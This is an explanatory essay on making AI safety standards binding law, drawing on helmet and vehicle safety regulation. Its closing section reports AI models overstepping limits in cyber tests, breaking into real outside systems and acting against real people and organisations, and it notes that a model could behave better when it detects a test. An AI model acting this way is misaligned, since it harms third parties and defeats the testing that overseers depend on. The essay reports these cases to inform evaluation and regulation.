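# Industry-Wide AI Safety Standards: From Expert Drafts to Binding Rules

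## What a safety standard is, and the argument for making one compulsory

A safety standard is a written technical specification for making a product or running an organisation safely, agreed on by a recognised body of experts. Cars, electrical appliances, toys and factory machines all have them. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and the law does require it for many dangerous products.

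One proposal for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would extend this arrangement to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Experts would write the technical safety requirements, and regulators would make them compulsory for every developer, much as happened with cars. Peter Cihon set out an early version in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). Testing and securing an AI system costs money and can delay its release, so a company that does both carefully may lose customers to one that does neither. A rule that binds both companies would remove that disadvantage. But the proposal depends on claims about engineering, committees, law and commercial rivalry, and any of these could be wrong even if the others were right.

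### From standard to binding rule: the bicycle helmet

In the early 1990s an American helmet maker could choose among several voluntary standards from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the Snell Memorial Foundation and ASTM, formerly the American Society for Testing and Materials. These are standards bodies, which draft specifications, usually through committees of engineers, manufacturers and other interested parties.

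Congress made helmet standards compulsory with the Children's Bicycle Helmet Safety Act of 1994. Every helmet made after 16 March 1995 had to conform to at least one existing standard, either one named in the Act or one added by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator of consumer goods. The Commission then combined these standards into a single rule. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998) records that the Commission published two drafts, received 68 outside comments, and issued the final text in March 1998, which took effect a year later. The rule kept the limit that ANSI, Snell and ASTM already used for how hard a blow may reach the head. The second draft had proposed a stricter limit for children's helmets, but the final text dropped it. The rule's new parts included a test that the helmet stays on during a fall and a requirement that helmets for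 children under five cover more of the head.

The result was a binding rule, meaning a requirement that a public authority can enforce with penalties, whoever drafted it. A helmet that fails any part of it violates the Consumer Product Safety Act. CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* summarizes the central test for manufacturers. A tester straps the helmet to a dummy head containing an accelerometer. The head then drops about two metres onto a flat steel anvil, or about 1.2 metres onto a hemispherical or kerb-shaped one. The helmet fails if any impact produces a peak above 300 g, three hundred times the acceleration of gravity. The tests use at least eight samples of each size, and six of the eight first spend hours in the cold, in the heat or under water.

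Regulators call checking whether a product or firm meets a standard conformity assessment. The maker, a private auditor or the state can do it. For helmets, the job is mainly the maker's or importer's. They must run a reasonable testing programme, certify on a label that each helmet complies, and keep the test records for at least three years. If the Commission's staff ask for the records, the firm has 48 hours to produce them. The Commission can also test helmets itself, and it looks for the combination of anvil, impact point and temperature that is worst for each model. Private auditors check compliance with ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Firms around the world held more than 360,000 ISO 14001 certificates in 2017, according to Cihon, and certifying a single site could cost more than $100,000.

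Actual usage is less tidy than these definitions. The Commission's helmet rule and the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the American rules on cars, are both binding, yet both have "safety standard" in their titles. Writers on AI use the word even more loosely. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that it is often unclear what people mean by it. *Safety standards*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies it to any policy of a certain form that an AI laboratory either agrees to follow or must follow by law. Trade law uses the word more strictly. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, as the US International Trade Administration explains it, standards are voluntary, and the mandatory measures that governments impose are called technical regulations. The distinction matters here because the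 proposal is to turn voluntary standards into mandatory rules.

### Design, performance and management requirements

Safety requirements also differ in which stage of a firm's work they regulate. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish requirements that apply when the firm plans, when it acts, and when its product or side effects reach other people.

A design requirement applies when the firm acts, and it specifies how the firm must build its product. One example is a rule that a car's brake lamps must shine red, which an inspector can check by looking. For AI, Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, point to a provision of the European Union's AI Act on the "statistical properties" of the data that developers of certain AI tools use to train their models. Coglianese and Lazer call this kind of rule technology-based, and *Regulatory Markets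 for AI Safety* (2020) calls it prescriptive.

A performance requirement specifies a result and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. A car, for example, must stop within a set distance from a set speed, whatever kind of brakes it has. Coglianese and Crum observe that a braking system with AI in it can take the same test as one without. For an AI model that answers questions on any subject, a performance requirement might be that the model gives no meaningful help, in a fixed series of trials, to a person trying to make a biological weapon. Someone would have to choose the trials and define what counts as meaningful.

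Management requirements apply at the planning stage and oblige a firm to study its own risks, decide how to control them, and keep to those decisions. The car industry has ISO 26262, a standard for managing the safety of a vehicle's functions over its whole life, from design onwards. An example in AI is the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering, among other things, its risk thresholds, how it assesses its models against them, how it decides whether to release a model, and how it protects the model from theft. The developer would set its own thresholds, though the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework as a whole. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison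 of American state bills and foreign approaches, lists safety frameworks, their publication and risk assessment among the measures that recur.

Food safety helps to show how a government can regulate a plan. Federal inspectors in American meat plants had long judged carcasses by look and smell, which does little to reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture also required each plant to have its own safety plan. The plant had to list its hazards, find the points in its process where it could control them, set its own limit for each point, monitor the limits and keep records. Inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, and a plant breaks the rule if its plan falls short of the government's criteria or if it ships contaminated meat. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this approach suits industries whose firms differ widely and whose effect on the public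 is hard to measure directly. Under it, regulators face a harder question than they do with a drop test, since people disagree about what good management is.

Most real rules combine more than one type of requirement. In the helmet rule, the 300 g limit is a performance requirement, the ban on anything that projects more than two millimetres from the inside surface is a design requirement, and the duty to run a testing programme and keep records is a management requirement.

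### Frontier models and the harms in view

The proposals at issue cover only frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. By that definition, a model can leave the frontier simply because better ones appear. A law needs a more stable test, and drafters have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a foundation model as one that learns from a broad set of data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. It counts a foundation model as a frontier model if its training, including later adjustments, took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

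In the framework for legislation that it published in June, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, set the threshold ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but covered only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore fall outside the House bill's definition, but its developer, if large enough, would fall under Anthropic's. Both computation thresholds are proxies for what a model can do. Anthropic concedes that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability may then make more sense.

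The same framework names four harms at which the requirements aim:

- biological weapons, where a model helps someone to make or improve a pathogen or toxin;
- cyberattacks, where a model finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems, or helps a person to do so;
- loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways that its developer and users can no longer direct or stop;
- automated research and development, where AI speeds up work in fields that make the other three dangers worse.

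Automated research is on the list because it could speed up the others. If AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than the people preparing for them expect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names the same four and compares the regulation they require to that of cars, aeroplanes and drugs.

The House bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control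 of its developer or user. The bill does not list automated research as a separate item.

These definitions leave out many of the harms people complain about in AI. Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, social media algorithms that showed a girl material about suicide, and an experimental hiring tool that favoured men. Such cases belong mostly to the law on particular products and uses. The argument for a common frontier standard concerns harms that could come from the general model itself, whatever product it is used in.

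### The argument in six premises

Cihon was writing in April 2019, at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when the worry was that countries would compete for AI industry by keeping regulation light and that laboratories in a race would neglect precautions. Cihon proposed that experts reach a consensus on standards through committees at existing organisations, such as ISO or IEEE, the engineers' association responsible for the Wi-Fi standard. Trade agreements, national laws, government purchasing and private contracts would then give the standards force. Cihon noted that the leading AI laboratories that shared this worry were conspicuously absent from the committees. The environmental standard ISO 14001 had induced many firms to spend heavily on better practice without solving the larger environmental problems, and Cihon expected AI standards to be a partial remedy too.

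O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed the call some years later, while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Their plan had two steps: identify the best technical measures against catastrophic AI failures, then ensure that frontier developers adopt them, for instance by legal mandate. The plan relies on many unstated assumptions, which are included in the version of the argument below.

1. It is possible to write AI safety down as a requirement that someone can check. O’Keefe and colleagues hope that research will produce methods of training and testing clear and general enough for a law to adopt.
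2. Experts can draft the requirement without bending it to their employers' interests. Industry employees fill many of the seats on standards committees. The procedures of a well-run standards body, such as a balance of members and a right of appeal, exist partly for that reason.
3. A lawful route turns the draft into a binding rule. An American regulation can simply name a private standard, a technique that lawyers call incorporation by reference. The EU more often passes a law in general terms and has standards bodies supply the detail afterwards.
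4. Without a common rule, a firm that pays for safety loses ground to one that does not. Cihon compares such cases to pollution, where each business gains by ignoring the standard whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone complied. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Telephones are different, because a maker whose phones cannot reach other phones harms itself, and so a standard for connecting them needs no policing.
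5. The rule reaches every relevant rival. That means any firm, at home or abroad, that could otherwise take customers or the technical lead by skipping the requirement.
6. Firms will therefore support the rule. A developer that would like to spend more on safety, and holds back only for fear of its competitors, has reason to welcome a duty that falls on all of them.

From these premises it follows that binding standards, with experts as their drafters, are a workable way to govern AI.

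A sound rule is possible only if its requirements can be checked, it can be drafted fairly, and there is a legal route to making it binding. The argument for compulsion rests on the claim that careful firms lose ground to their competitors. If safety paid for itself, publishing a good standard would be enough, and firms would adopt it voluntarily, as they did Wi-Fi. The rule also has to cover all competitors, because otherwise the law would put the firms it binds at the same disadvantage that careful firms faced before. Support from firms is helpful but not essential, since a legislature can bind an unwilling industry. Without that support, the rule would be harder to pass and enforce.

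## Vehicle safety standards as the model case

American carmakers had private safety standards for decades before they had public ones. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a standards body founded in 1905, wrote specifications for many parts and materials, including headlamps, brake fluid and seat belts. Governments adopted them piecemeal. Congress required brake fluid on sale to meet federal specifications in 1962 and did the same for seat belts in 1963, but it didn't require cars to have belts. Some states did, including Wisconsin, which required front belts from the 1962 model year. In 1965 the General Services Administration, which buys the federal government's cars, published a list of safety features it would require.

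### How the standards became law

About 50,000 people died on American roads in 1966. The year before, the lawyer Ralph Nader had blamed car design for such deaths in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The House passed its vehicle safety bill by 371 votes to 0 in August. According to the University of Delaware Library's history of the bill, the law that President Johnson signed on 9 September was much stricter than his administration's first draft.

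That law, the U.S. Congress's *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, directed the Secretary of Commerce to issue the first standards by 31 January 1967, less than five months after the signing, and to base them on "existing safety standards". New and revised standards were due a year later. The encyclopedia entry *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* gives SAE's standards as an example of what the drafters could use, and adds that the later federal standards did not need any such basis. The new agency, which became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970, issued about twenty standards in early 1967, taking most of their content from SAE and from the government's purchasing list.

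The standard on steering wheels, number 203, is a good example. In a head-on crash, the rigid steering column of an older car could crush the driver's chest. SAE had a laboratory procedure for measuring this danger, in which a machine drives a torso-shaped block into the wheel. The federal standard adopted SAE's procedure by name and limited the force on the block at 15 miles per hour to 2,500 pounds, except for a few thousandths of a second. General Motors had already begun to fit collapsible columns to its 1967 models, and from 1968 every maker had to pass the test.

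The Act also required every standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety, and be stated in objective terms. Anyone a standard would harm had sixty days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, and carmakers soon did. In the most successful challenge, Chrysler persuaded a court that the agency's crash dummy was not an objective instrument.

The carmakers' trade association first asked Congress to leave car safety to the companies and a joint commission of the states. Once a federal law looked certain, the carmakers bargained over its terms, and Nader (2006), in *NHTSA's Past and Potential*, recalls months of battles in both houses with their lawyer, Lloyd Cutler. One provision suited them well because it barred states from keeping a different standard for any aspect of a car's performance that a federal standard covered. A firm that sells the same car in all fifty states has good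 reason to prefer one rule to fifty, even if that rule is fairly strict. But a state could still demand more of the cars it bought for itself, and a carmaker could still lose a lawsuit over an injury even if its car met every standard.

The companies still objected to what the single rule required. In 1971 Lee Iacocca, then president of Ford, told President Nixon in a secretly taped meeting that "safety has really killed all of our business", a remark that the Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* lists among other industry warnings. American car sales reached a record in 1973.

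### Self-certification and recall

An American carmaker can sell a new model without the government's permission if it certifies that the vehicle meets every applicable standard and attaches a permanent label to it. NHTSA buys a sample of cars and tests them. Under the 1966 Act, its inspectors may also enter factories, and carmakers must keep the records that would reveal a violation. The original penalty was $1,000 per vehicle, up to $400,000 for a related series of violations, which a large manufacturer could easily afford. By 2015, Congress had raised the maximum to $105 million.

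A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, because no set of tests covers every part. The Act therefore has a separate rule for defects. A maker that finds a safety defect must write to the owners, and if the agency finds one first, it can order the maker to write to them. In 1966 makers only had to notify owners. Congress added free repair in 1974, and the modern recall dates from then. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes the American standards as "largely self-administered" and the agency's recall power as "limited and reactive".

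European governments check cars before they are sold. A manufacturer submits a representative vehicle, an approved laboratory tests it, and a national authority grants a type approval that is valid across the European Union. The manufacturer must then show that the cars leaving the factory match the one that passed. Officials see the evidence earlier than in America, but it comes from a vehicle the manufacturer has prepared. Volkswagen exploited this for years with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. American investigators exposed the fraud in 2015, and the EU has since given the European Commission power to test cars already on sale and to fine their makers. Developers of AI models could face the same suspicion, since a model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave better in the test.

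### How many lives the standards saved

Kahane (2015), in *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, a report for NHTSA, estimated that safety technology in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. This estimate is the usual evidence for treating vehicle safety standards as a model.

NHTSA (2015) explains the method. The agency has recorded fatal crashes since 1975 and has statistical estimates of how much each technology reduces the risk of death. A lap and shoulder belt, for instance, cuts that risk by about 45 per cent for someone in the front seat of a car. If 100 people died wearing such belts, about 100 / (1 − 0.45), or 182, would have died in the same crashes without them, so the belts saved about 82 lives. Kahane's model removes the technologies in this way and adds up the extra deaths. An extension covers the years before 1975.

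The total measures what the technology achieved, including equipment that makers installed before any standard required it and improvements that no standard ever required. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* credits the 600,000 lives to the federal standards, which is more than the calculation can support. Seat belts are the largest item in the breakdown that Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reproduces, at 329,715 lives, compared with 79,989 for energy-absorbing steering assemblies. But most Americans did not wear belts until the states began to make belt use compulsory in 1984, so much of the saving from belts is due to laws about drivers.

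A newer and larger estimate comes from Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), who examined the costs and benefits of the standards from 1968 to 2019. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives their estimate as more than 860,000 deaths prevented. Collision Repair Magazine's *Half Century Study* reports the estimated benefits as $17.3 trillion and the costs as roughly $1 trillion. Even if the true benefit were a quarter of that, it would be about four times the cost.

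The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that vehicle safety standards had saved few lives, if any. Peltzman used data from the years before regulation to predict what the death rate would have been without it, and found that the actual rate after 1966 was no lower. Fewer occupants died than the trend implied, but more pedestrians did, and crashes that only damaged property increased. Peltzman's explanation was that people who feel safer drive faster and less carefully, which shifts some of the danger from occupants to people outside the car.

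This is also a serious objection to Kahane's method, because a model that starts from the crashes that happened cannot show whether safer cars caused some of them. Critics responded by challenging Peltzman's statistics. Leon Robertson pointed out in 1977 that the data included motorcycles and other vehicles the standards did not cover. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that the result depended heavily on the form of the equation, and that reasonable alternatives showed the standards saving a substantial number of lives. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later compared American states as they adopted belt laws and found no significant sign of riskier driving, although the laws saved fewer lives than NHTSA had predicted. Some drivers probably do offset part of the safety benefit by taking more risks, but the evidence that they offset all of it is weak.

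None of these figures isolates the effect of making a standard mandatory. Electronic stability control and rear-view systems offer better evidence, because NHTSA promoted both through its consumer safety ratings before requiring them. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2024) reports that only about 70 per cent of vehicles had them during that period. Publicity and competition produced much of the adoption, but left nearly a third of new vehicles to be covered by the mandate.

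### Why the agency turned from standards to recalls

After the first burst of standards, the agency found new ones much harder to issue. It proposed a rule on airbags in 1969, then spent more than a decade adopting, delaying and rewriting it. The 1977 version required new cars to protect people automatically, either with airbags or with belts that closed on their own, starting with some 1982 models. In 1981 the Reagan administration withdrew the rule. The agency reasoned that makers planned to fit automatic belts in almost all their cars and that owners would unhook them.

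The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for it in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The Court said that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags, and that it had given no reason for not doing so. Under the ruling, an agency needs a reasoned case to withdraw a safety rule, as it does to adopt one. The ruling did not itself require airbags. Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring them in all new cars from the 1998 model year, almost three decades after the first proposal.

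Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that, starting in the mid-1970s, NHTSA largely shifted from writing standards to ordering recalls. They put much of the blame on the courts, which made recalls easier to defend than standards. A new standard requires carmakers to adopt something few cars yet have, so the agency must predict how it will perform, and judges demanded strong evidence for those predictions. A recall requires only proof that a part has been failing, and judges rarely interfered. But defects cause a small share of crashes, and Mashaw and Harfst doubted that recalls did much for safety.

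The same could happen to an AI regulator. An order to fix a model that has already misbehaved is easy to justify, but requirements meant to prevent a novel catastrophe rest on predictions almost by definition.

### Automatic emergency braking

The latest major American vehicle standard covers automatic emergency braking (AEB), software that uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does too little. In 2016, 20 manufacturers with more than 99 per cent of the American market voluntarily committed to fitting AEB to nearly all new vehicles. They made the agreement with NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

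The 20 automakers kept their commitment. About 90 per cent of the light vehicles made in 2022 had some form of AEB, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced on 2 December that the last of the 20 had met the final target, which covered heavy pickups and vans. But the target was modest. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, even if the car still hit the obstacle.

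NHTSA judged that this was not enough, since the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur at speeds above 25 mph. Congress had ordered a binding rule in 2021, and the agency issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 in the spring of 2024. The agency relied largely on ISO specifications for the artificial pedestrians and cars in its tests, much as its predecessor had relied on SAE.

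| | 2016 commitment | FMVSS 127 as issued in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | Slow down by 10 mph in one test, at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at speeds up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid contact in tests by day and in the dark |
| Coverage | 95 per cent of each maker's vehicles | Every new light vehicle |
| Deadline | 2023 for lighter vehicles, 2026 for heavier ones | September 2029, or 2030 for small makers |
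| If a maker falls short | Bad publicity | Civil penalties and recall |

The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. That is less than $25 for each of about 15 million new vehicles. Most would need only better software, and about one in twenty would also need a radar as a second sensor. NHTSA also had a reason to make pedestrian braking mandatory that bears directly on AI. The braking protects people who did not buy the car, so a manufacturer cannot count on customers to pay for it.

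The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the rule. NHTSA's amending notice of November 2024, published under the same title as the rule, clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and refused the other requests. The Alliance sued on 17 January 2025. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025), it said it did not oppose the technology, on which its members had spent more than a billion dollars. It objected to the requirement to avoid contact altogether, which its president, John Bozzella, called "practically impossible with available technology". Bozzella said only one vehicle in the agency's own tests had met the stopping requirements. The Alliance preferred the European standard, under which a system may pass by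 making a collision less severe. Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule, But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023) notes that European law had already made AEB standard in 2022, along with lane-keeping, drowsiness detection and speed warnings, which the American proposal left out.

No court has ruled on the merits. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the court in February 2025 to suspend the case while it reviewed the rule, and that the case was still on hold in April 2026. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The proposal still has to go through public comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change, even though its announcement is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

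NHTSA's test results are mixed on whether the technology was ready. In 2024 the agency wrote that many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided collisions in its tests, even at speeds above those in its existing procedures. But its preliminary tests of 2025 models, which it cites for the delay, found that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. This gives the industry's complaint some support. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, noting that 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of AEB and that makers had more than five years to prepare. The 90 per cent figure is a weak argument because it counts systems that need only meet a far easier test. The preparation time is a stronger argument, since makers tend to solve a hard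 problem when a deadline forces them to. NHTSA also estimated in 2024 that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year.

The dispute suggests that firms will not welcome every safety duty that applies to all of them. FMVSS 127 binds every carmaker that sells in the United States, so none would lose customers to a rival that skipped the work. Carmakers sued anyway, through an association that represents nearly all of them. A common rule removes the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions alone, but firms still face the cost of compliance and the risk of penalties for missing a target that their engineers are unsure they can meet. Under the commitment, the companies chose a level they knew they could reach. Their request for the European standard suggests that they would also have accepted a mandate near that level.

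### What carries over to AI

Much of vehicle safety law could carry over to AI. A frontier developer could certify its own models, keep records that inspectors may read, and face penalties for a false certificate. A public body could buy access to a model and test it, as NHTSA does with cars. A duty to report and repair defects would cover dangers that the written tests missed. Recalls might be easier, since a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it within hours, while a car owner has to visit a garage. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies.

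In 1966 Congress could demand standards within five months because SAE and the government's own buyers had already written them. The gravest AI risks have no comparable set of tests with a known relation to the harm. Automatic emergency braking is a closer precedent because the knowledge needed for a standard did not exist at the start. Research on the technology and on ways to test it began in the 1990s. NHTSA was testing systems by 2010 and spent most of the following decade on a pedestrian test procedure, including the size and moving limbs of the mannequin. The binding rule came in 2024, and manufacturers may not have to comply until 2031.

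Car regulators can also use accident data to judge their standards. The United States had 39,254 road deaths in 2024 and has about two million rear-end crashes a year, enough for regulators to see which equipment works and to correct standards that do not. Frontier AI rules aim to prevent harms, such as an engineered pandemic, from happening even once. Years without a catastrophe would not show whether a standard had prevented one, so regulators would have to rely on tests and near misses.

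Finally, cars change more slowly than AI models. A test from 1967 can still apply to this year's steering wheel, and the five years that NHTSA first allowed for emergency braking fitted automakers' redesign schedules. Frontier AI developers release new models several times a year, and the previous year's tests may not cover those models' abilities. The 1966 Act normally required at least 180 days between issuing a standard and enforcing it, which is long enough for a developer to replace the AI model that the standard's drafters had in mind.

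Self-driving cars have brought part of this difficulty into vehicle regulation. D'Agostino and colleagues expect opaque software and systems that keep learning to make safety standards for these cars a continuing problem. One of their two proposals is to reform the federal standards. The other is the "safety case", in which the manufacturer presents a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicle is acceptably safe where it will drive. Nuclear and maritime regulators already use safety cases, which an independent body reviews.

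## Writing a requirement that can be tested

The 1966 Act required every vehicle safety standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. These three conditions still bind the Secretary of Transportation under the current law (govinfo, *§ 30111. Standards*). Congress could copy them word for word into an AI statute, but the first premise of the argument for binding AI standards holds only if someone could then write an AI requirement that satisfies them.

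### The three conditions in court

The fullest early interpretation of the conditions is in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Detroit. Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers asked the court to strike down NHTSA's Standard 208. The standard would have required every new car from August 1975 to protect its occupants in a crash even if nobody had fastened a seat belt, which in practice meant installing airbags.

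The companies argued that a standard meets the first condition, practicability, only if the equipment already exists and is ready to install. The court disagreed because Congress had considered and rejected an industry proposal to tie the standards to the carmakers' own pace of innovation. Practicability covers engineering and cost. The agency may force carmakers to spend more on safety technology than they would choose to, but it may not demand the impossible or drive a carmaker out of business. Airbags were close enough to production to count as practicable, since General Motors had announced that its 1975 cars would have passive protection as standard equipment.

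The companies also said that airbags did not meet the need for safety, because belts were better. The court accepted that belts work extremely well when people wear them. In a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents, nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt died in a crash below 60 miles per hour. But only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans used their lap belts, and 1 to 5 per cent used the combined lap and shoulder belt. Choosing between the two devices was the agency's job, and it had evidence for its choice. This condition is fairly easy to meet, and an AI regulator addressing a documented danger could probably meet it too.

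The standard failed the third condition, that it be objective. The court held that a requirement is objective if the test gives identical results when repeated under identical conditions, if a rational procedure can demonstrate compliance, and if the verdict rests on instrument readings instead of people's opinions. The court explained that it was this strict because carmakers certify their own cars and face heavy penalties if they are wrong, so they need to know that the government's test will give the same result as their own.

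Standard 208 measured injury with a crash dummy, whose description NHTSA had taken from an SAE document called J963. Two laboratories could follow that document and build different dummies. The neck could be stiff or floppy, which changes the forces on the head. The chest could vary enough to change the peak deceleration, and the head could vary enough to change the readings of the accelerometer inside it. SAE's subcommittee had noted in 1971 that the document described a research tool and could serve only as a guide. NHTSA replied that the dummy was the best available. It also promised to excuse a car that failed the government's test if the difference between two dummies explained the failure. But officials would have had to judge the cause of the failure, and the court wanted it determined with instruments. The court struck the dummy from the standard, told NHTSA to specify a better one,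 and postponed the airbag deadline until a reasonable time afterwards.

Judge William Miller dissented on this point. Miller thought "objective" should simply mean measurable. The same standard required a dummy to stay inside a car as it rolled over, which anyone can check by looking, yet the majority's definition would rule out that requirement. Miller also saw no reason why the government alone should have to develop the test, and warned that the ruling would postpone a life-saving device indefinitely. Rhule recounts in a later paper on crash dummies that NHTSA wrote new specifications and in 1973 created a separate part of the federal regulations for them. The problem with the dummy therefore delayed the programme by about a year. Airbags took another quarter of a century to reach all new cars, mostly for other reasons.

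Chrysler shows the risk of turning an expert document straight into law. J963 was useful to researchers, who could allow for its gaps, but it became inadequate when a company could be fined over a test result.

### The Head Injury Criterion

NHTSA's measure of damage to the head shows what a mature requirement looks like. In a crash test, instruments in the dummy's head record its acceleration from moment to moment. A formula, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), turns that record into one number:

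HIC = the maximum, over all t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub>, of (t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>) × [average acceleration between t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub>]<sup>2.5</sup>

Time is in seconds and acceleration in g. The computer calculates a score for every stretch of the record up to 15 milliseconds long and keeps the highest, which must not exceed 700.

Suppose the head undergoes a constant 60 g for 15 milliseconds. Sixty to the power 2.5 is about 27,900, and multiplying by 0.015 gives a score of about 418, so the car passes. At 80 g the score is about 859, and the car fails. Raising the acceleration by a third roughly doubles the score because the exponent gives acceleration more weight than duration. The limit for a constant 15-millisecond blow is about 74 g, but a much harder blow can pass if it is short enough. For example, 150 g for two milliseconds scores about 551.

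The score matters because researchers have linked it to the risk of injury. At a HIC of 1,000, an average adult has roughly an 18 per cent chance of a severe head injury and a 55 per cent chance of a serious one. A limit of 700 therefore still allows some risk, and someone had to decide how much was acceptable. Once the limit was set, a carmaker and a regulator with the same recording could not disagree about whether the car passed.

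### An AI requirement in the same form

A requirement like this one has four parts: its scope, the conditions of the test, the measure and the limit. Help with cyberattacks is a good case for trying the same form on AI, because computers can score much of the work. A draft might read:

> A developer may release a frontier model only if the model, with its release safeguards in place, gives meaningful help with a cyberattack in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials of the standard test.

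| | Head injury in a car | Help with a cyberattack | What nobody has settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | New passenger cars | Models above a threshold of training computation | The threshold; use inside the company; models with published weights |
| Test conditions | A crash into a barrier at a set speed, with a specified dummy | Requests for help against simulated networks | The attacker's skill, tools, time and number of attempts |
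| Measure | HIC over at most 15 milliseconds | Share of trials in which the model gives meaningful help | What counts as meaningful, and who decides |
| Limit | 700 | 1 in 10,000 | The number, and the harm it corresponds to |

Current American proposals set thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, even though scope looks like the easiest part to write. Published weights raise a less obvious problem, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. The Sixth Circuit faced a similar problem with soft-top convertibles, which cannot pass a rollover test that a car with a steel roof might. The vehicle statute requires the agency to consider whether a standard suits each type of vehicle, and the court also sent that part of the rule back so that it would not force convertibles off the market. If Congress copied the vehicle law, developers of open models could make the same argument,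 although a convertible mainly endangers the people who choose to ride in it.

Test conditions for AI are about as developed as the 1971 dummy was. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. AISI switched off Claude Mythos 5's cyber safeguards, deliberately gave it internet access, and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Giving models internet access was AISI's usual practice at the time, but no longer is. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Another laboratory could reasonably have withheld internet access or kept the safeguards on, and would have learned something different about the same model.

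Sometimes the tester does not know the actual test conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that one of the company's partners had built. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed a further set with internet access that contained the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A written specification would not have prevented the error, but an inspector could have checked the actual set-up against it.

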